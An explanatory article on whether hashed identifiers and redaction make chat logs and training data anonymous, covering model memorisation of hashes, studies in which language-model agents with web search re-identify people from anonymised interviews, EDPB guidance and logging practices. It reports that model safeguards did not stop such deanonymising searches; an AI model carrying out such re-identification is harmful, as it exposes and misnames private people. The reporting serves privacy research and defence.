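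Language models memorise some passages from their training data and can repeat them word for word. If the shop's chatbot repeats Nora's sentence with the placeholder EMAIL in it, the placeholder reveals nothing about her, because every customer has the same one. If it repeats the sentence with her hash, someone who knows her email address can hash it and confirm that the sentence is hers. A company that has hashed the same address in its own file can link the sentence to her record there.

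Looking random does not protect a hash from memorisation. In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024), researchers inserted random strings into ordinary text and trained models on them repeatedly. The more entropy a string had, the more easily the models memorised it.

General-purpose models have also repeated identifiers from their training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), researchers got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to repeat random identifiers used for tracking adverts and hashes that programmers use to label versions of their code. Some of the random identifiers had appeared in only a few documents. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reported that ChatGPT had repeated random identifiers too, including an exact bitcoin address.

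*Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) tested MD5 and SHA hashes from a question-and-answer site whose text was in the training data of BLOOM, a large open model. The researchers checked whether BLOOM predicted these hashes better than random strings of the same kind, and could tell from this that it had been trained on some of them. But they had started from the 50 most frequent hashes of each type, which would appear far more often than Nora's. One was the MD5 hash of an empty text, which turns up in many error messages.

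Researchers have found that models memorise hashes and other random strings. None of these studies tested the hash of a person's email address or phone number, or used a repeated hash to match someone's records, so the danger to Nora is a reasonable inference from their results.

A keyed hash would prevent outsiders from testing guesses, but the same identifier would still produce the same string in every file hashed with that key. The shop also can't undo a key leak by rehashing its files, because the trained model may still contain the old hashes.

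Hong and colleagues cite evidence that removing only some identifiers may lead a model to memorise others that remain in the data. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports several memorised addresses, including one from the energy company Enron that a model produced just before a passage about a women's national sports team.

### Can a language model work out who it is anyway?

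In the newest test, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) asked language models to name the people behind anonymised interviews. To know the right answers, Wen and Li started with 822 real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to web pages about their work. A language model used these pages to invent an interview with each person about using AI in their job. Wen and Li removed names from the interviews and reviewed them for other direct identifiers. Human readers could not tell a sample of the interviews from real ones.

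The five most successful model set-ups, all with web search, correctly named 47–48% of the people. Three freely downloadable models correctly named 15–28% without searching, using what they had learned in training. The models' stated confidence was also a useful guide to accuracy. In the six strongest set-ups with web search, 89–97% of the names given with high confidence were correct.

Wen and Li then compared ways of protecting 143 of the interviews in which at least one model had already named the person. They averaged the results over twelve set-ups.

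| Treatment of the interview | People named correctly, on average |
|---|---|
| No further treatment | 75.1% |
| Presidio masks names, places and similar details | 62.0% |
| Presidio, then paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| Redacting phrases that a specially trained model marks as identifying | 35.1% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 34.2% |

In 85.3% of cases, at least one set-up still named the person after Presidio had masked the interview. Presidio had changed only 0.42% of the characters, because most of the clues were in ordinary phrases. A job description combined with a project and a period of years can identify someone without a name, as can a phrase like "the only vet on the island".

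False details worked better, but at least one set-up still named the person in 99 of the 143 interviews. Some models detected contradictions among the details, treated them as transcription errors and kept their original answer. False details also make the training text less accurate. Misleading a model can also harm someone else. In the main test, when a model found the right person in its search results but rejected them, it usually named another specific person instead.

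These rates overstate the risk for the average person, because all 822 people had described themselves publicly and at least one model had already identified each of the 143. Wen and Li found 43 matches that passed their checks (3.4%) in 1,250 real anonymised interviews that Anthropic had published. Nobody has confirmed those matches, because the true names are not public. Nora's risk depends on how much about her is online. A vet whose practice has a website is easier to find than a customer who has never appeared on one.

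*SurrogateShield* (2026) tested whether a language model could recover the missing values themselves. In a trial with 100 messages, the model recovered 1.53% of the values replaced with placeholders and none of those replaced with invented values. Placeholders may help a model guess by showing where something is missing, but the trial was too small to settle this. The low rates don't contradict Wen and Li's findings, because Nora's message contains plenty of clues to who she is even though it has hardly any to her phone number.

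Krčo and colleagues tested for both kinds of failure. They used US census data to create 100 fictional people and had a language model write medical consultations, chatbot conversations and meetings that mentioned details about them. They ran each text through an anonymisation tool, then prompted GPT-4.1 to infer the details from the result. They counted a person as re-identified if GPT-4.1 recovered a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or enough other details that fewer than five Americans would be expected to share them.

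| How the text gives the details | No tool | Presidio | Average of all tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a standard form | 100% | 41% | 44% |
| In an unusual form, such as slang or odd formatting | 98% | 77% | 69% |
| Only by implication | 32% | 30% | 28% |

The researchers deliberately chose people with unusual combinations of details, so these figures don't describe a random customer either. But they show that the tools hardly reduced the risk when a text only implied the details. Presidio's performance also depended heavily on the language. In a smaller comparison using standard forms, the re-identification rate after Presidio was 48% in English, 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese, while GPT-4.1 anonymised text about equally well in all three.

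In one method, a language model looks for clues and another rewrites the text to remove them. This reduced re-identification to 2% for details in a standard form when the researchers told it exactly which kinds of detail to hide, but the rate was 56% with Presidio's general list. An engineer using this method on support chats would have to anticipate that "only vet" and "island" are clues.

### What the EDPB's draft on web scraping asks for

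The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, a consultation draft from July 2026, cover private companies that collect text from the web to train generative AI or reuse a dataset someone else collected. They don't cover a company's own customer data, such as the shop's chats, though the GDPR still applies to it.

Before collecting data, a company should consider whether synthetic data would be enough, define precisely what data it needs, and exclude websites that typically contain certain kinds of data or clearly object to scraping. After collection, the EDPB suggests "syntax-based filtering", which uses patterns to find identifiers. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* gives social security numbers as an example. Where feasible, the company should also anonymise or pseudonymise the real data, or replace some or all of it with synthetic data.

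Pattern-based filters suit identifiers such as email addresses, which most of the datasets above already remove. Tests by Wen and Li and by Krčo and colleagues suggest that such filters rarely make a text anonymous. Plain hashes are also a poor way to follow the advice on pseudonymisation, because the EDPB expects a pseudonym to depend on a secret.

These measures can help a company justify training on personal data without consent. A company relying on its legitimate interest must show that people's rights don't outweigh that interest, and the EDPB lets safeguards count in the company's favour. These safeguards include pseudonymisation, deleting or anonymising personal data as soon as possible, and limiting what a model memorises. The consultation closed at the end of October 2026, and Reed Smith did not expect a final version before the end of the year.

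Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) criticises how the draft treats safeguards a company adds after training. The EDPB accepts that developers can't yet really delete personal data from a trained model. A filter on the model's output only stops the data from appearing, so Privacy World argues that crediting a company for a filter rewards its effort without reducing the intrusion. Redaction before training avoids this objection for every identifier the software finds.

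## Are chat logs with hashed user identifiers anonymous?

Chat logs with hashed user identifiers are usually not anonymous. Hashing the user field hides one value, but the rest of the record may still include the customer's name, address and description of their problem. Because each customer's hash stays the same, it also links everything they have typed over several months into one profile.

### What a log entry holds

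Suppose Nora Vale asks the shop's chatbot when her replacement fridge will arrive. The shop hashes her email address and logs the exchange:

| Part of the entry | Invented content |
|---|---|
| User | 7c1e (the hash of her email address) |
| Conversation | a random code |
| Network address | 203.0.113.47 |
| Time | 4 June, 08:12 |
| Prompt | "Nora here, the vet on the island. Has my new fridge left yet?" |
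| Tool call | find open orders for customer 88213 |
| Tool result | vaccine fridge, to 3 Harbour Row, due Thursday |
| Output | "Hello Nora, your fridge should arrive on Thursday." |

A tool call is a language model's request to other software, such as a request to look up an order. Nora typed only her first name and job, but the tool call added her customer number and street address, so the log entry identifies her even if nobody recovers her email address from the hash.

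OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for software monitoring data, publishes a list of what a program can record about each request to a model. The list, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, includes the conversation's identifier, the model's name, any error, and the length of the prompt and answer. Developers can also choose to record the full messages and the inputs and results of tool calls. The project warns that messages are "likely to contain sensitive information".

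An entry often includes the whole chat so far, because many applications resend the earlier messages to the model with each new one. If Nora gives her phone number in the first of ten messages, a log of the full requests contains it ten times.

Copies of the entry also end up in other systems. The shop keeps one in its own application so that Nora can scroll back through the chat. Its engineers may send another to a monitoring service, often run by a different company, to trace faults. The model provider receives the prompt and may store it to check for abuse. Outside evaluators may get a sample to rate. If Nora asks the shop to erase her chats, it has to find all of these copies.

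### Official advice on hashing users

Model providers want to know which requests come from the same person so they can act against one abusive user without cutting off a whole application. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* therefore recommend sending a "safety identifier", a string unique to each user, with every request, though this is optional. OpenAI tells developers to hash the username or email address to "avoid sending us any identifying information", and mentions neither a salt nor a key. Its page on safety checks gives the same advice for internal user IDs.

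A hash keeps OpenAI's staff from reading Nora's address in the user field. But internal IDs are often short numbers. Nora's customer number has five digits, so hardware like Marx's could hash all 100,000 possibilities in about 0.1 milliseconds.

If Nora has her own account with the model provider under the same email address, the provider could find her among the shop's users, much as Facebook matched BetterHelp's customers. It could also link her chats with the shop to those in a banking app that hashes her address in the same way. A plain hash doesn't prevent such comparisons, though nothing in OpenAI's instructions suggests that the company makes them.

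Anthropic's optional user field should contain a random ID, a hash or another opaque value, not a name, email address or phone number. Anthropic says it may use the value to help detect abuse. A random ID works as well as a hash for this, because Anthropic only has to recognise a returning user.

Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a service that passes an app's requests to several model providers. Vercel accepts a random ID or a hash as the user identifier, and tells developers that the identifier shows which user sent a request without sending "anything that identifies that person".

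That claim is hard to reconcile with the EDPB's 2026 draft, under which identifying people means distinguishing them so that someone can treat them differently. A provider does this when it blocks one user's identifier, even if the identifier is random. If the provider works only on the shop's behalf, the shop's knowledge of who Nora is also counts.

The advice for monitoring software is less consistent. OpenTelemetry's *User*, a list of standard fields, includes one for a hash that links a user's records "in anonymized form". OpenTelemetry's *Enduser*, a similar list, includes one for a random value with no direct link to the person's identity, but labels it "linkable PII" (personally identifiable information). Both values link a user's records, but the random one has the more cautious label even though it is harder to match to a person by guessing.

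OpenTelemetry's *Handling sensitive data* gives an example that replaces a user ID with its SHA-256 hash, then warns that hashes are "reversible in practice" when the possible inputs are few and predictable. OpenTelemetry's *Redaction Processor* (2026) documents a tool that replaces sensitive values with asterisks unless the developer chooses a hash function. The project recommends keyed hashes over plain ones for values that are easy to guess, such as IP addresses. The page describes the tool as "one line of defence" and not a complete answer to privacy law.

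Microsoft's redaction tool, Presidio, also offers hashing as one of several treatments, though the default is a placeholder such as PHONE_NUMBER (*Presidio Anonymizer*). Since February 2026, the tool has added a random salt before hashing to prevent guessing attacks, so the same phone number no longer gives the same hash every time (*Changelog*, 2026). Developers who need matching hashes must supply their own salt of at least 16 bytes, but the changelog entry includes no instruction to keep it secret.

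| Documentation | Suggested treatment | Salt or key | Description of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety identifiers | hash of a username or email address | none mentioned | contains no identifying information |
| Anthropic, user field | random ID, hash or other opaque value | none mentioned | opaque |
| OpenTelemetry, user fields | hash of the user | none mentioned | "anonymized" |
| OpenTelemetry, sensitive data | hash of the user ID, among other options | none mentioned | possibly not anonymous enough |
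| OpenTelemetry, redaction tool | asterisks by default, hash if chosen | key recommended for easily guessed values | one line of defence |
| Presidio, hash option | hash of the detected text | random salt by default | no longer matches unless the developer supplies a salt |

### What people type into chatbots

People write to a chatbot for help with a particular problem, and often paste in the letter, contract or email that caused it. Much of the evidence comes from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. Its creators offered free access to the chatbot and asked users to consent to publication. According to their 2024 paper, the dataset includes hashed IP addresses, along with each user's state, country and request headers, which contain technical details such as browser type. They added these so researchers could study how use varies by place and over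 time.

*Trust No Bot* (2024) examined what WildChat's users disclosed. Detection software found personal details even in requests that don't sound personal, including 48% of those for translation and 16% of those for code editing. Someone who wants a letter translated usually pastes in the whole letter, including the names.

These rates don't measure how many users someone could identify. A name in a translated text may belong to a public figure, and the detector may have been wrong. People who agree to publish their chats in exchange for free access may also be either more or less guarded than most users.

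The software also missed a great deal that the researchers found, including sexual preferences in requests for stories, drug use in requests for explanations, and private messages about work and money that users had pasted in word for word. None of this has a fixed format that pattern matching could detect. A sexual preference seldom identifies anyone by itself, but a reader who identifies the user from something else in the log also learns the preference.

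Some people named in a chat log have never used the chatbot. If Nora asks for help with a letter to a farmer who hasn't paid his bill, the entry contains his name and his debt, and hashing Nora's email address doesn't remove them.

### One hash, many chats

Suppose Nora also uses a general-purpose chatbot that labels her conversations with a keyed hash, and she never types her name. In January she asks about vaccine storage, in March about ferry timetables, in May about a choir piece for altos, and in June about a school with fewer than twenty pupils. Any one of these chats could have come from thousands of people, but the shared hash links all four to the same person.

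As a rough calculation, if each such detail fits one person in 20 and the details are independent, five of them together fit one person in 3.2 million (20⁵). In a country of 60 million, that leaves about 19 people, and a sixth detail leaves about one. Real details overlap, since people who ask about ferries are more likely to live near small schools. Identifying a user would therefore take more than six details, but a regular chatbot user provides hundreds.

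If each conversation had a new random code instead of a hashed user identifier, a reader would have clues from only one chat at a time, unless the contents of the chats made it possible to link them.

### Naming people from their conversations

Three studies from 2026 tested whether language models with web search can do this work. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) started with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. All of them had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers knew who they were. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, usernames and other direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent who the person was.

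The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 (67%) and wrongly named 25. It gave no name for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost one to four dollars. The researchers think a skilled investigator could have used the same clues, but might have needed hours for each person. The agent identified between 25% and 52% of the people in two smaller sets of Reddit users.

People who link to their LinkedIn profile aren't hiding their identity, and the researchers acknowledge that these users' profiles are much easier to identify than most. They expect the rate of wrong answers to generalize to other people better than the rate of right ones. The agent wrongly named about 7% of the Hacker News users. If it also wrongly named 7% of ordinary chatbot users but correctly named only another 7%, half of the names it gave would be wrong.

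The test closest to an LLM log used interviews that Anthropic had partly redacted and published in December 2025, in which an AI asked professionals how they use AI in their work. Lermen and colleagues chose 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The agent gave names for 11 of them. The researchers judged nine of the names correct and rejected the other two because details in the transcripts contradicted them. The nine are 27% of the 33 scientists, or 7% of the 125 in the dataset. The two wrong names are 6% of the 33, close to the Hacker News figure, though two cases are too few to prove much.

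Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, had already linked six of 24 interviews with these scientists to particular publications. Most papers have several authors, so this uniquely identified only some of the interviewees. Li used widely available models, found that their safeguards didn't prevent the search, and notified Anthropic.

Wen and Li searched all 1,250 interviews and had to check for false matches. In one group of results, 61 named an individual, but 60 of them had only led back to Anthropic's published dataset. Wen and Li matched a smaller share of people than the other two studies did, probably in part because only 125 of the interviewees were scientists, whose publications make them unusually easy to find.

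None of these researchers could check their interview matches against the true names, though a match that fits every detail in a transcript is probably right. The interviews were also about people's work, which is often public, while a chat about a rash may contain fewer clues that someone could look up. But a year of chats from the same user would probably include some about her job.

Text can also link two logs whose hashes don't match. Lermen and colleagues compared Hacker News accounts with LinkedIn profiles without using web search, and set their method so that 99% of the matches it reported were correct. It found 45.1% of the true pairs, while a method adapted from Narayanan and Shmatikov's work on film ratings found 0.1%. When matching people across film discussion groups on Reddit, the new method found only 2.8% and the older one found none.

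These tests were easier than a real search, because everyone in one set also appeared in the other. But even if two companies hash the same customers' addresses with different keys, someone may still be able to join their chat logs.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

A US court has considered whether removing identifiers protects chat users well enough to let outsiders read their conversations. The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. They asked for a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations to see how the chatbot had used their articles.

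OpenAI agreed to remove identifying details from the sample but objected to handing over all of it. It argued that almost all of the conversations were unrelated to the case, and that a complete conversation reveals more about a person than a single prompt and answer.

In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole de-identified sample. In December she declined to reconsider, pointing to the removal of identifiers and to a protective order that limits who may see the conversations and what they may do with them. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026.

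OpenAI's argument about complete conversations had some merit, since researchers in the 2026 studies identified people from details that remain after names are removed. But the judges didn't have to decide whether the logs were anonymous. They weighed the publishers' need for evidence against the users' privacy, and counted the protective order as one of the safeguards. A court can punish lawyers who break such an order, but no such order binds a company that buys a chat log or a thief who steals one.

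### Search data for Google's rivals

European regulators faced a similar problem in 2026. The Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest online platforms, requires Alphabet, Google's parent company, to share search data with competing search engines. The data includes what people typed, which results they saw and which they clicked. Alphabet must first anonymise the data about the people who searched.

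The European Commission drafted rules on how to do this and asked the EDPB for comments. The board's chair, Anu Talus (2026), sent them on 5 May. The draft rules required Alphabet to remove direct identifiers and other identifying details, and to make the metadata less precise. They also required contracts restricting what the recipients could do.

The board welcomed the technical measures, some of which the Commission had strengthened after earlier discussions. But it wanted the rules to state explicitly that changes to the data must remove most of the risk of identifying people, and that contracts should deal only with the risk that remains. By that standard, a shop couldn't just hash its user field, leave the chats unchanged and rely on an evaluator's promise not to try to identify anyone.

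The EDPB accepted contracts even in this supporting role partly because the Commission would impose them through a binding legal act. It cautioned that the same measures might not be enough to anonymise data elsewhere, stressed that its comments were not a general endorsement, and asked the Commission to monitor how the measures worked in practice.

Two of the comments apply particularly well to chat logs. The duty to anonymise covers only the person who typed the search, so the GDPR still protects anyone named in it, like the farmer in Nora's letter. The board also noted that chatbots with search functions could receive the data. It expected this to affect how companies reuse the data and how easily someone could identify the people in it.

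### Protecting the whole log

The safest option is for the shop not to log prompts at all. By default, software that follows OpenTelemetry's conventions should not record instructions, messages or outputs. The shop can still see which requests failed, how long each request took and which model answered, but not why the chatbot told Nora that her fridge would arrive on a Sunday. It may therefore want to keep the text of a small sample of chats, or of chats in which a customer reported a problem.

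The shop can also make the metadata less precise. OpenTelemetry suggests dropping the last of the four numbers in an IPv4 address, which leaves 256 possible addresses, or keeping only the month and year of a date. Engineers investigating a fault need exact times from the last few days, but rarely from a year ago.

Redaction works best before the first copy leaves the application. If the shop redacts only its own database, the monitoring service still has the original. The software should also check tool calls, where Nora's street address was. OpenTelemetry's redaction tool can delete every field that isn't on an approved list, so it also removes new fields until someone approves them. But if the prompt is on the list, the tool removes only text that matches its set patterns, so "the vet on the island" would remain.

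The user field needs a value that outsiders can't guess and that recipients can't use to match their records with each other's. The shop could give the model provider one random ID for Nora and the monitoring service another, or use a separate secret key for each. The ID sent to the provider has to stay the same for as long as the shop wants the provider to recognise repeated abuse. Evaluators who rate single chats don't need to know which ones came from the same customer, so the shop can leave the user field out of their copy.

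Deleting old entries limits how far back a profile can reach. If the shop keeps chats for 30 days, a thief finds one month of Nora's questions instead of three years. The shop has to delete the copies too. A court can order a company to stop deleting chats, but the order can't bring back those already erased. In May 2025, in the publishers' case, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, and the obligation lasted until September.

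For sensitive data in live systems, OpenTelemetry advises storing the content separately and putting only a reference to it in the monitoring records. If the shop does this with the text it keeps, most engineers can trace a fault without having access to the chat. The few who can open the chat can still identify the customer waiting for a fridge, so the shop should record who reads which conversation and why.
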